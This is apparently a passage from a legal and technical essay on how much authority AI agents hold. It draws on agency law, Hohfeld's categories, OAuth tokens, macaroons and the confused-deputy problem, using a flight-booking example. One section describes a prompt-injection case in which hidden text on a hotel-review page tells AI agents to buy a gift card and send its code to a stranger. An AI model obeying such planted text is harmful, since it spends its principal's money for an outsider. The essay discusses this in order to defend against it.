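In the first stage, the AI only drafts, and the prescription takes effect when the physician approves it, as when a doctor signs something an assistant has written. From the second stage on, prescriptions take effect before anyone looks at them, and the physician can only correct them later. According to Nolla, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, they would disagree with fewer than 20 of the 500 prescriptions in the second stage, assuming one per patient, and would normally find out within a day or so. In the third stage, nobody would look at most of the prescriptions a physician would disagree with. That seems tolerable for acne cream,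 where the wrong product usually means a rash or a few wasted weeks, but it would be much less tolerable for heart medication.

In Utah, software can issue prescriptions, but each one goes out under the license of a human physician, who is the prescriber of record. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains that its agreements don't license AI companies to practice a profession and affect only the state's administrative enforcement. The most plausible Hohfeldian reading is that the physician still holds the power to prescribe, and the state has let the physician exercise it through software. To allow this, the office needed the signature of the agency that regulates the profession, so the two jointly hold the power to grant such exceptions.

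Utah can't confer more power than it has either. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. She asked whether federal law allows an AI tool to prescribe at all, or only licensed human physicians. If it allows only humans, it may matter a great deal whether the physician of record is really the one prescribing.

The contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids Nolla to disclaim legal liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service. This is close to the protection Maya needs against her own agent's provider, but it imposes a duty on Nolla rather than a disability. If Nolla included a disclaimer anyway, it would break its agreement with the state, but a court would have to decide under other law whether the disclaimer was effective against a patient.

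Some in Utah's government think the state grants these exceptions too freely. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board complained that it had learned too late of an earlier pilot, in which a company called Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. It has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the AI office about new proposals.

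### What "handle my booking" includes

Even when Maya can delegate everything, she may not want to. Once she has made a contract, it gives her several more powers. *Contrary-to-Duty Rights* (Dong, van der Torre and Yu, 2025) distinguishes some of these with the example of a city that hires a contractor to renovate a park and then pays late. Under one kind of contract, the contractor automatically gets a claim to compensation. Under another, the contractor has only a power to recognize the breach, and has no claim until it uses that power. It can also wait, or the two parties can agree on a new deadline. In some circumstances they can end the contract.

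Using one of these powers can destroy another. Dong and colleagues write this as two rules, in which V is recognizing the breach, R is revising the contract, and ⊥ is a contradiction:

- ⟨V⟩[R]⊥: the contractor can recognize the breach, and after that no revision is possible.
- ⟨R⟩[V]⊥: the parties can revise the contract, and after that nobody can recognize the old breach.

In Hohfeld's terms, each act creates an immunity against the other. The rules apply to one breach at a time, so the parties can still revise the contract if something else goes wrong later.

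If an airline cancels a flight in the United States, the passenger can generally get a refund, but usually not after accepting a replacement flight. If Maya's AI agent clicks "Accept new flight", it uses her power to change the contract and ends her claim to a refund, which she may have wanted.

Dong and colleagues also propose that an AI agent represent each party and choose among the available acts. The agent gives each reason a justifying weight, which helps make an act permissible, and a requiring weight, which helps rule out the alternatives. One act is permissible against another if its justifying weight is at least as great as the other's requiring weight. It is required if its requiring weight is also greater than the other's justifying weight. In their example, a 30-day extension has a justifying weight of 5 and a requiring weight of 4, while recognizing the breach has a weight of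 3 for both. Since 5 ≥ 3 and 4 > 3, the contractor's agent must prefer the extension to claiming compensation.

A small change in one weight would alter this result. One reason for the extension is that a sanction would hurt the city's reputation, which has a requiring weight of 2. If that weight were 1, the extension's total would fall to 3, and the agent could permissibly claim compensation instead. Dong and colleagues are offering a proof of concept, and they leave the weights to policy, precedent and evidence. But the contractor might be surprised to learn that its own agent had delayed its payment partly to protect the city's reputation. A human agent who owed the contractor loyalty would at least have to ask the contractor first.

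Dong and colleagues' model assumes that the agent may use any of its party's powers. Maya's agent has only the powers she gave it, and her instruction, "handle my booking", doesn't specify them. The table covers the situation after she has bought the $380 ticket. It applies the test for actual authority, which is what a reasonable person would take her to mean. It also adds the powers to form a contract and to waive a claim, which Dong and colleagues don't treat separately.

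| Power | Example | Does "handle my booking" include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Form a contract | The agent pays $35 for a checked bag | Probably, if she has said that she is bringing one. It doesn't include a $900 ticket on another airline. |
| Vary the contract | The agent accepts a departure 20 minutes later | Probably. A departure on the next day is a different trip, and the agent should ask. |
| Waive a claim | The agent takes a $50 voucher and gives up a refund | No. She loses money for something that she may never use. |
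| Terminate the contract | The agent cancels the ticket | No, unless she has said that she no longer wants to go. |
| Demand a remedy | The agent applies for a refund after the airline cancels | Only if she doesn't want the replacement flight. Asking for compensation that leaves her other options open is fine. |

The agent can do a lot without asking Maya as long as she can still change her mind, but it needs clearer authority to give something up on her behalf. Human agents work in much the same way. For example, a lawyer can run a client's lawsuit for years but still needs the client's decision to settle it.

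### Passing a power on

Suppose that Ben is busy and asks his colleague Carla to find Maya's flight. Ben's power to buy a ticket doesn't automatically include the power to pass it on to Carla. As Blycha and colleagues explain, an agent can delegate with the principal's express or implied authority, and can delegate a purely ministerial act without it. The legal maxim *delegatus non potest delegare* (a delegate cannot delegate) is therefore too strong. Typing in Maya's passport number is ministerial because it takes no judgment, so Ben can have an assistant do it. But he needs Maya's authority to let Carla choose the flight, because Maya picked Ben for his judgment and has never met Carla.

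Section 3.15 of the Restatement lets an agent appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so. If Ben has actual authority, Carla becomes an agent of both Ben and Maya, and Ben is responsible to Maya for what Carla does. Ben has apparent authority if Maya told him to do the job himself but led others to believe that he could bring in help. Carla could then bind Maya, although Ben would have broken his instructions. If Ben has neither actual nor apparent authority, his request gives Carla no power to bind Maya. Ben's actual authority to spend $400 can never give Carla actual authority to spend $500.

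AI agents already pass work to other AI agents. Kolt notes that by most accounts they aren't legal agents. Section 3.15 therefore applies to them at most by analogy. Blycha and colleagues think the reason for the old maxim may still apply, and more strongly, because an AI agent can create others at machine speed and in numbers no principal could review.

A useful test is whether a new company has become involved. If Maya's agent starts five copies of itself to search five websites, the same provider runs all of them, so it seems sensible to treat them as one tool. Maya would hardly expect her agent to request permission for each copy. If it instead hands the booking to another company's travel agent software, a company she never chose has her passport number and influences which flight she gets. This is much more like Ben asking Carla. If the first provider is Maya's legal agent, as it may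 be, section 3.15 could apply directly to the companies. The first provider would need Maya's authority to appoint the second as a subagent and would have to answer to her for the second's mistakes. Maya would then not have to work out which of the two caused the problem.

Blycha and colleagues would give each new AI agent a credential derived from its creator's and subject to the same upper limit, with a record of its acts that the principal can see. Authorization software can narrow permissions as they pass from one agent to the next. But limiting each agent doesn't necessarily limit what the agents do together. If five copies can each buy one flight for up to $400, Maya can end up with five tickets and a bill for $2,000 even though every copy obeyed its limit. To prevent this, the power to buy "one flight" has to end for all the copies once any of them uses it.

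Kolt has also asked to whom such a sub-agent should disclose information. Human sub-agents owe duties to both the agent who appointed them and the principal. If the same applied here, and the second company's software told Maya's agent that the fare was nonrefundable, somebody would have to make sure that Maya was told too.

### A statutory list and a traffic light

Legislators could also bar people from delegating certain acts to AI agents, even if they may delegate the same acts to a human. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, propose a list of such acts for the European Union. It could cover the sale of core assets, structural changes to a company, and commitments above a threshold that depends on the sector, such as €1 million. German law already has a similar rule for human agents, under which even a general commercial agent can't sell the principal's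 whole business or land. Hacker and Holweg's main worry is that outsiders can manipulate AI agents, for example with hidden instructions on a web page. With a list, a manipulated agent couldn't bind a company to the sale of its factory, and buyers would know in advance which deals they couldn't rely on.

The proposal covers both transactions that no agent may conclude and transactions that need extra safeguards. A flat ban takes away the principal's power to delegate, even if the principal understands the risk and wants to take it. Trading firms have let software commit large sums for years, and a ban with a low threshold would stop them. Requiring a human to confirm the deal seems better for most of the listed transactions, because the principal can still use an AI agent for everything up to that point. It also fits the reason for the list, which is that AI agents can be manipulated. That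 reason should weaken if agents become harder to manipulate, whereas the reasons for making people vote in person or write their own wills don't depend on how good the agent is.

The list would give Maya little protection. Most people would be ruined long before their AI agent spent €1 million, and an agent could empty a $30,000 savings account without reaching the threshold. A company wouldn't be fully protected either, since an agent could sign 20 contracts for €900,000 each. The rule would need to count related commitments together, but a seller often can't see the agent's other commitments.

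Hacker and Holweg also propose an "authority traffic light". A principal would choose among standard grades of authority in advance, and the agent would show the grade to people as a color and to other software as a machine-readable certificate. Because the certificate is separate from the conversation, a manipulated agent couldn't gain authority by claiming to have it. The abstract describes the system as based on operational risk, but the detailed proposal leaves the choice of grade to the principal. Utah's approach is closer to staging by risk. Its AI office generally requires a tool to reach a set rate of agreement with clinicians before it gets more freedom, and in the Doctronic pilot each group of medications now has to qualify separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group.

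Under this proposal, a limit that the principal doesn't communicate would affect outsiders only if they knew or should have known about it. This is worse for Maya than ordinary agency law, which normally wouldn't let an airline hold her to the $620 ticket if it had only her agent's word for a $700 limit. Under Hacker and Holweg's rule the airline probably could, unless she had disclosed her $400 limit. Businesses can reasonably accept this, and German law already treats company directors this way, but it is harder to justify for someone who has just installed a shopping app. Hacker and Holweg exclude consumer law from their paper and suggest that the rules might be optional.

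They use Air Canada's chatbot as an example. They argue that if a label had said the chatbot could give information and sell ordinary tickets but couldn't grant rebates, anything it declared about rebates would have been void. That would defeat a claim that the chatbot had changed the contract. But Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, and the label would have said the chatbot could give information.

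A single color is also too coarse for "handle my booking". Maya might want her agent to buy a bag and accept a 20-minute delay without asking, but never to give up a refund. She would need a separate light for each power, which is more settings than most people will want to fill in. The provider's defaults would therefore probably determine what most users have delegated.

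## How authorization software expresses delegated authority

When Maya's AI agent orders a ticket, the airline's computer has to check whether the order is authorized. Many services keep an access list, a table of who may do what with each account or file. Whoever sends a request proves who they are, usually with a password, and the service looks them up in the table. Other services accept a credential that itself determines what its holder may do, much as a theater admits anyone with a ticket. These services only need to check that the credential is genuine and covers the request.

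Both methods determine whether the airline's computer carries out the order. Whether Maya then owes the fare depends on the law of agency and contract. But the software controls much of what an agent can do in practice, and its records may be the best evidence of what Maya agreed to.

### Sharing a password

The simplest way for Maya to let an agent use her airline account is to give it her password. The airline's software then can't tell the agent from Maya, so the agent can do everything she can, including spending her miles or changing her email address, even if she only wanted it to look up a fare.

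*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists other problems with sharing a password. The agent's provider has to store the password, typically in readable form, so a break-in at the provider exposes everything the password protects. Maya can't restrict the agent to part of her account or to a single week. To shut out one agent, she has to change the password, which also shuts out every other service that uses it.

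### OAuth and its scopes

OAuth 2.0, the standard that Hardt's document defines, lets Maya approve a token for the agent instead. The token covers only certain named permissions, called scopes. OAuth gives names to four parties. Maya is the resource owner and her agent is the client. The authorization server issues tokens, and the resource server holds her account. The airline may run both servers. In the most common version, they go through these steps:

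1. The agent sends Maya's browser to the authorization server, along with the agent's own identifier and the scopes it wants, such as "read bookings" and "create bookings".
2. Maya logs in there, so the agent never sees her password. The server asks whether she agrees to the request.
3. If she does, the server sends her browser back to the agent with an authorization code. The code works only once and should expire within ten minutes.
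4. The agent sends the code to the authorization server and proves that it is the client that made the request.
5. The server checks the code and issues an access token.
6. The agent attaches the token to its order. The resource server checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the order, and then carries it out.

The extra step with the code keeps the token out of Maya's browser, where other software might copy it.

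*The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) revises the OAuth standard and was still a draft in September 2026. It doesn't define any scopes. The airline normally decides which scopes exist, and its server may grant fewer than the agent requested. If the airline offers only "create bookings", Maya has no way to put her $400 limit into the token, and a $620 order passes the check in step 6. Extensions to OAuth let a client request structured details such as an amount, but they help Maya only if the airline supports them.

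Most tokens are also bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Hardt and colleagues recommend tying each token to a secret key that the client must prove it has, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

### Acting for Maya and being Maya

Suppose that Maya's assistant passes the job to a booking sub-agent, which needs a token of its own. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), define a way to trade one token for another. The new token can work in two ways. Under impersonation, it identifies only Maya, and as far as the airline's computer can tell, it is dealing with her. Under delegation, the token identifies both Maya and the software that is acting for her. The main part of such a token might look like this:

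```
{
  "sub": "maya",
  "scope": "create-bookings",
  "act": {
    "sub": "booking-subagent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" (subject) field identifies Maya. The outer "act" field identifies the current actor, and the "act" field nested inside it identifies the previous one. A related field, "may_act", identifies a party eligible to become the actor and act for Maya. If Maya's original token names the sub-agent in this field, the authorization server can use that to decide whether to give the sub-agent a token.

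Apparent authority is hard to apply when the airline thinks it is dealing with Maya herself. With an "act" field, the airline at least knows that it is dealing with an agent, and which one.

The standard does much less to control the chain. The airline must ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request, so the assistant's name in the inner field is only for information. Each server also decides whether the new token should be narrower than the old one.

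### Credentials that the holder can narrow

Under token exchange, an agent has to go back to a server each time it needs a narrower token for a helper. Capability systems can avoid this. A capability is an unforgeable reference to something, such as a file, that lets its holder use it, so the service doesn't need to look up the holder's name.

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, in *Macaroons* (2014), describe a credential for websites that works along these lines. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add a restriction, called a caveat, and pass on the result without contacting the service. Macaroons rely on HMAC, a standard function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work backward from the code to the key. The airline has a secret key K and starts with a random number n:

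- s₀ = HMAC(K, n)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "at most $400")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "search or buy only")

The macaroon contains n, the two caveats and the last code, s₂. Its holder can add a third caveat by using s₂ as the key for the next code. To remove the second caveat, the holder would need s₁, which isn't in the macaroon. When the airline receives the macaroon, it recomputes the whole chain from K and compares the result with the last code. It then checks that the order satisfies every caveat.

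"Macaroons: Cookies with Contextual Caveats for Decentralized Authorization in the Cloud" gives the example of an online forum with a macaroon for blocks 100 to 500 of a storage service, valid until May 8. The forum gives a user access to block 235 alone, from one network address, until May 1. The user's macaroon contains both dates and both limits apply, so the user's access ends on May 1.

One disadvantage of this design is that only the service with the secret key can check a macaroon. Madden (2024) adds, in slides on using macaroons with OAuth, that macaroons have no formal standard, which may discourage companies from adopting them.

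### Maya, her assistant and a booking sub-agent

The same rule works for any chain of delegations. The sub-agent can perform only the actions that every delegation in the chain allows, and the lowest spending cap applies.

| Step | Allowed actions | Most per ticket | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| The airline allows Maya | search, hold, buy, change, cancel | $5,000 | no end date |
| Maya allows the assistant | search, hold, buy | $400 | Friday midnight |
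| The assistant allows the sub-agent | search, buy, change | $450 | Thursday, 6 p.m. |
| **The sub-agent can actually do** | **search, buy** | **$400** | **Thursday, 6 p.m.** |

If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the three sets of actions, the sub-agent can take only the actions common to all three, A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ A₃. Its cap is min($5,000, $400, $450) = $400. It can buy a $380 ticket on Wednesday. A $420 ticket is within the assistant's limit but over Maya's, so the airline's software rejects it. The sub-agent can't change a booking either, because the assistant never had that permission. Each further delegation can reduce what the next agent can do but never expand it, just as Ben can't give Carla more actual authority than he has.

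The cap in the table applies to each ticket, so, as with the five copies of Maya's agent, it doesn't limit her total spending. Limiting the total requires somebody to keep count, because a macaroon doesn't change when an agent uses it. The count must also stay accurate when several agents buy at once. If two sub-agents check at the same moment and both find $400 left, both may go ahead. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposal for companies, deals with this by reserving the amount before issuing a single-use credential. It checks limits on single transactions and on the total.

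The parties also have to agree on what the words mean. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, note that narrowing a scope requires an ordering of scopes from broad to narrow, and that this ordering differs between fields. A computer can check that $400 is less than $450, but it can't determine whether "change" includes paying for a better seat unless somebody has defined the term.

### The confused deputy

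Narrow credentials matter most when an agent has more access than the people who influence it. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the classic case, a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form that a machine can run. The compiler recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company licensed it to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records.

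Users could choose where the compiler put its debugging output, and one of them gave it the name of the billing file. The compiler had a license to write in that directory, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources. It was supposed to use the company's license for the statistics and the user's access for the debugging output, but it couldn't specify to the operating system which one it was using. Blocking the name of the billing file wouldn't have protected the other sensitive files. The company added a command for switching between the two authorities, and then found that some programs needed more than two.

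Hardy's solution was capabilities. Instead of typing a file's name, the user would have to give the compiler a capability for that file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one.

An AI agent that reads web pages and email is in much the same position as the compiler, because it has Maya's login and card but strangers wrote most of what it reads. Suppose a page of hotel reviews contains hidden text that tells AI agents to buy a $400 gift card and send the code to an address. The page's author can't use Maya's card, so the text is aimed at an agent that can. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The compiler at least received the file name in a place meant for file names, whereas a language model receives Maya's instructions and the reviews as one stream of text and may not reliably tell them apart.

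Capabilities help Maya less than they would have helped Tymshare. Hardy could rely on the compiler to use each capability for its proper purpose. But an AI agent that follows the hidden text will use Maya's card to buy the gift card, and the payment system can't detect the reason for the purchase.

But a narrow credential limits the damage. If the agent can pay only for one ticket, from one airline, for at most $400, hidden text might get it to buy a bad flight but not a gift card. Maya's provider could also split the job between two agents, one that reads the reviews and has no card, and another that has the card and receives only a flight number from the first.

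### Designs made for AI agents

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, Tobin South and colleagues extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, the OpenID Foundation's standard for confirming who a user is. Maya would log in to an identity provider, register her agent there, and sign a new kind of token. A website would then check three tokens:

- The **user's ID token** identifies Maya, as in an ordinary login.
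- The **agent-ID token** identifies the agent, and can describe what it is able to do.
- The **delegation token** authorizes this agent to act for Maya. It refers to the other two tokens, so nobody can use it for a different agent. It also contains her limits and an expiry time, and can include a summary of the agent's goal.

One of their examples shows how a website could use more information about an agent. A doctor's AI agent logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The portal gives it a patient's whole record, including a specialist's video, which the agent can't process. The agent makes a diagnosis from the text alone, with a standard warning that the doctor overlooks. If the agent's token had recorded this limitation, the portal could have requested that a human review the video.

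South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks from limits on resources such as folders, databases and websites. They would mainly enforce limits on resources, because ordinary software can do this reliably even if somebody tricks the language model. The user would describe the limits in plain English, a language model would turn them into formal rules, and the user would review the result. This should work well for an employee who wants to keep an agent out of the finance folder. It works less well for Maya, because the same airline account offers both the flights she wants and the flights she doesn't. An agent with access to that account can buy a $380 ticket to Portland, Oregon, or to Portland, Maine.

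South and colleagues also argue that sellers who can verify a delegation will rely less on apparent authority. That is true of orders within Maya's limits, but a signed token can also create apparent authority. Suppose Maya writes "about $400", the model turns it into a limit of $4,000, and she approves the rules without noticing. South and colleagues warn that users may miss such errors, and that people who get too many approval requests stop reading them. The airline would then have a document signed by Maya with a $4,000 limit, and could probably hold her to a $3,000 ticket.

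Ibrahim and Li think tokens are a poor fit for AI agents because a token's contents stay fixed after a server issues it, and a long chain of agents needs many tokens. Hardt and colleagues consider the fixed contents an advantage, because the service applies its policies once, when it issues the token, and afterwards only has to check that the token is valid. The disagreement matters in practice because the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting AI models to tools, requires OAuth 2.1, according to Ibrahim and Li.

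They propose a graph instead, a live record of how users, agents and resources are related, which the system consults at every request. For a given folder, the rule is:

who may view it = people with access ∪ (agents in scope ∩ agents with a delegation)

An agent is "in scope" if it has an active session in the part of the organization that the folder belongs to. It has a delegation if a chain of delegations connects it to a person who may view the folder. In the paper's example, Bob may view an engineering folder and delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent also has an active session in engineering, so it can view the folder. When the hour ends, the delegation expires and the agent loses access. Bob could add other conditions, such as a limit on how many times agents may pass the delegation on. The company doesn't have to rewrite its rules for human employees, because the agents' permissions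 are added to them.

The basic rule, though, doesn't depend on whom the agent is working for. Suppose Alice, who isn't allowed to view the folder, uses the same agent for another job in engineering. The agent is in scope, and Bob's delegation still connects it to the folder, so it could read the folder while working for Alice, which is the confused deputy problem again. A company could prevent this by giving the agent a separate identity for each user.

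Ibrahim and Li also base their idea of delegation on contract law, where the word means getting somebody else to perform one's duty, as when a builder hires a painter. But the graph records which agents may view or edit what and contains no duties, so Hohfeld would have called Bob's delegation the grant of a privilege. The design also assumes a central system that all the agents can reach and trust. A company can set one up for its staff, but Maya, her provider and the airline don't share one.

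### Work on standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still mostly collecting views. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and how organizations should issue and revoke its keys. Its February announcement, NIST (2026), also invited comments on preventing prompt injection. According to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, NIST received over 600 formal responses and plans a project to demonstrate how companies can identify and authorize agents.

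The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has received more specific proposals. McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards have no consistent way to represent an agent that acts for a user. Under this proposal, every token would separately identify the registered software, the person who authorized the action, and the actor who carries it out. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) address the nested "act" fields in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. They propose common rules for preserving and checking a chain of actors as it gets longer, with six versions that differ in how much of the chain each recipient sees. Both are drafts by individuals, and the IETF may never adopt them.

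### What a token does in Hohfeld's terms

Hohfeld's categories fit these standards fairly easily, though they aren't part of them. A token gives an agent technical ability and often records permission, possibly from two parties. When Maya clicks "Allow", she gives up any complaint against her agent for using the scopes she approved. When the airline's server issues the token, the airline usually gives its own permission. Either permission can exist without the other. For example, the airline may issue a token that covers purchases Maya has told her agent not to make.

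A token doesn't create a legal power by itself. A thief with a copy of Maya's token ordinarily can't bind her, and clicking "Allow" wouldn't have given Mrs. Mitchell's agent a power she lacked.

A token does not limit a legal power by itself, either. Suppose Maya's token has a $400 cap, and her agent emails a travel agency to ask for a $620 ticket. The agency has often taken the agent's orders and never sees the token. If Maya paid for the earlier orders, she may owe the $620 through apparent authority, even though no software authorized the purchase.

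In Hohfeld's terms, clicking "Allow" is an authorization, which is distinct from any power the law may attach to it. The token can still matter a great deal in court. The approval screen is evidence of what Maya communicated, and the token's contents are evidence of what the airline knew. Maya and the airline could also agree in advance that every order with a valid token binds her. That agreement would create the power, though consumer law might restrict it.

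### A record that keeps them apart

Scopes and "act" fields don't distinguish what an agent may do from what will bind its principal. *Provable Authority* probably comes closest to making this distinction, because it checks an AI agent against the same company record of authority that covers human staff. The table shows what a fuller record might contain for Maya's flight.

| Field | Example | What it answers |
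|---|---|---|
| Parties | Maya, her agent, the agent's provider, the airline | Who is acting for whom, and toward whom? |
| Ability | The agent can send searches and orders to the airline | What will the software carry out? |
| Permission | It may buy a refundable ticket, but must ask before buying a nonrefundable one | Would Maya have a complaint? |
| Power | An order for up to $400 binds Maya, and an order above that has no effect | Can the airline make her pay? |
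| Purpose | She needs to be in Portland, Oregon, for a wedding on Saturday | How should the agent interpret an unclear instruction? |
| Limits | One ticket, $400 in total including taxes, until Friday midnight | When do the permission and the power run out? |
| Passing on | One booking sub-agent, which may not delegate further | Who else may act? |
| Ending it | Maya can withdraw the authority, and the provider can shut the agent down | Who can stop it, and how? |

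The last row has two entries because ending an agent's authority to act for someone differs from ending its operation, and different parties may be able to do each (Ferreira, 2026, *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*).

Permission and power need separate fields because a principal may want them to differ. A company might tell its agent to ask before spending more than $5,000, but assure suppliers that they can rely on any order up to $10,000. A supplier that could see both limits would have reason to check whether anybody had approved an $8,000 order, and the assurance was meant to spare it that check. The company should therefore show the $5,000 limit only to the agent and its provider.

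Maya has a different reason for privacy, since an airline that knows she will pay $400 has little incentive to offer her a seat for $340. A caveat in a macaroon can require proof from another service, so Maya's bank could confirm that an order is within her limit, and the airline would check that confirmation without learning the limit.

Even in a record like this, the "power" field is only a statement, and its legal effect depends partly on who made it. If the provider filled in $700 and Maya never saw it, the airline has only the provider's word that she consented. The record should therefore include the exact wording she approved, with her signature on it.

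## Revocation and powers that cannot be revoked

Suppose Maya asks her AI agent to buy a flight, then decides to drive instead. She can normally end the agent's authority to bind her by telling it to stop. In Hohfeld's terms, she has a power over the agent's power. In *Hunt v. Rousmanier* (1823), Chief Justice John Marshall of the US Supreme Court explained that an agent's power to act for someone depends on that person's will, so it ends when that person withdraws permission. But if Maya revokes the agent's authority, a seller who hasn't heard about it may still be able to hold her to a purchase, and some powers continue even when everyone knows that the person who granted them wants to revoke them.

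### Offers and options

In Hohfeld's example of a mailed offer to sell land, A has a power to end the liability to B by withdrawing the offer before B accepts. If B pays A to keep the offer open for 30 days, B has an option, and A can no longer withdraw the offer.

Christopher Langdell, a leading writer on contracts, thought an offer could not be made irrevocable. A contract requires both sides to agree at the moment they make it, so on his view A could always withdraw an offer to B, and B could only claim damages for the broken promise. Hohfeld replied that Langdell had confused the offer with its legal effect. The offer is an event that is over once B has read the letter. The relation between B's power and A's liability continues for 30 days, and the law can stop A from ending it early. Courts were already doing this. A California judge explained in 1912 that someone who has taken payment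 for an option can't withdraw it during the agreed time, while someone who hasn't can withdraw at any point before acceptance.

Hohfeld called B's power "irrevocable" and wrote that A has no power to extinguish the matching liability. By his definitions, A is therefore under a disability and B has an immunity from losing the power. An AI agent whose principal can't revoke its power would have the same immunity.

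### How an agent's authority ends

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) lists the events that end a human agent's actual authority. Several take effect only when someone has notice, which generally means that the person knows of the event or has reason to know.

| Event | When Ben's actual authority ends |
|---|---|
| Maya revokes it | When Ben has notice, even if she had promised not to revoke |
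| Ben gives it up | When Maya has notice |
| They agreed on an end | At the agreed time, such as Friday midnight |
| Circumstances change | When Ben should reasonably conclude that she would no longer want the flight, for example because her sister has called off the wedding |
| Maya dies | When Ben has notice of her death. If the airline learns of it first, the airline can't rely on his authority either. |
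| Maya loses the capacity to make contracts | When Ben has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found her incapable |
| Ben dies | Immediately |

Determining when software has notice is harder. Suppose Maya presses "Stop" in the provider's app, and the message reaches the provider's server while the software is halfway through a checkout. If the provider is her legal agent, it has notice as soon as its server receives the message, and it shouldn't matter that the program placing the order hasn't read the message yet. If the software is only Maya's tool, nobody holds any authority for her to revoke. A court would then have to decide whether an order the tool sent after she tried to switch it off was still her act.

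### Why apparent authority can last longer

Revocation ends Ben's actual authority, but it doesn't by itself end his apparent authority. Under section 3.11 of the Restatement, apparent authority lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. Kleinberger (2011), in *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs*, calls this "lingering" authority and gives the example of a landlord who fires the manager of an apartment building and writes to the tenants. The next morning, before the letter arrives, a tenant pays the rent to the former manager. The payment counts because the tenant had no reason to think anything had changed, and only the landlord could have prevented the mistake.

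How long the authority lingers depends on the circumstances. A seller has more reason to check before a large transaction, or if the principal last confirmed the arrangement a long time ago. Lawyers call this the seller's "duty of inquiry", but Kleinberger points out that "duty" is misleading, because a seller who doesn't ask hasn't wronged anyone and owes no damages. The seller loses only the ability to rely on apparent authority. In Hohfeld's terms, asking is sometimes a condition of the agent's power to bind the principal.

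The same rule applies if the principal only reduces the authority. In another of Kleinberger's examples, a rodeo company's buyer truthfully tells a rancher that she may pay up to $2,500 per horse. The company later cuts the buyer's limit to $1,700 without telling the rancher, and three days later the buyer agrees to pay $2,200. The rancher can probably hold the company to the deal. An agent's own statement normally can't create apparent authority, but this one was true when she made it, and Kleinberger argues that an agent usually has authority to describe her authority accurately. If so, an AI agent that correctly tells an airline on Monday that its limit is $400 could bind Maya to a $380 ticket on Wednesday, even though she lowered the limit to $300 on Tuesday.

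Once the airline has heard from Maya herself, it has to be more careful with everyone who claims to speak for her. In a Minnesota case that Kleinberger describes, a company's president wrote to a supplier denying that the company owed it money. The supplier then got a vice president to accept the debt. The court held that the president's letter should have made the supplier question whether anyone else at the company could contradict it. If Maya tells the airline that her agent may no longer buy, the airline shouldn't accept a sub-agent's report that she has changed her mind.

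### Powers given as security

Contracts sometimes state that an agent's authority is irrevocable. In the UK Supreme Court's *Bailey and another v Angove's PTY Limited* (2016), Lord Sumption explained that the principal can usually revoke it anyway, and the agent can only claim damages. An agent owes the principal loyalty, and courts don't force people to continue a relationship of that kind. The contract therefore removes the principal's privilege of revoking but leaves the power, which is what Langdell wrongly believed about options. Similarly, a landowner who has promised not to sell to Z still has the power to do so.

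As an exception, the principal cannot revoke the authority if the parties agreed that it is irrevocable and the principal also gave it to secure an interest of the agent's own, such as a debt the principal owes the agent. The agent is then no longer acting purely out of loyalty, so the reason for letting the principal revoke the authority no longer applies.

Angove's, an Australian winemaker, sold wine to British retailers through an agent, D&D, which collected the price, kept a commission and passed on the rest. When D&D became insolvent in April 2012, two retailers still owed about A$875,000, and Angove's revoked D&D's authority to collect it. D&D's liquidators wanted to collect the money, keep the commission and leave Angove's to claim the remainder alongside D&D's other creditors. They argued that the authority was irrevocable because D&D needed it to get its commission.

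The UK Supreme Court decided for Angove's. The contract didn't say that the authority was irrevocable, and D&D could still recover its commission if the retailers paid Angove's directly. It also seemed unlikely that Angove's had agreed to risk 95% of the price so that its agent could be sure of 5%. The court said that an agent's wish to keep earning commission never makes authority irrevocable, but that a debt for commission already earned may do so if the parties clearly intended the authority to secure it.

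In *Hunt v. Rousmanier*, Rousmanier had borrowed money from Hunt and, as security, given him a power of attorney to sell Rousmanier's interest in two ships. The US Supreme Court held that Rousmanier couldn't have revoked this power while he lived, but that it ended when he died, because Hunt had to sign any sale in Rousmanier's name and no one can act in the name of a dead person. The power would have survived only if Hunt had also held an interest in the ships, as he would have under a mortgage. The two men had considered a mortgage, but their lawyer recommended the power of attorney.

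Hunt would probably do better today, because under section 3.13 of the Restatement, a power given as security survives its creator's death if the duty it secures does, and debts usually survive. The American Law Institute also distinguishes such a power from actual authority, because the holder uses it for their own benefit or a third person's. The power ends when the debtor pays, when using it becomes illegal or impossible, or when the person it protects gives it up.

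### Could a provider hold such a power over Maya's account?

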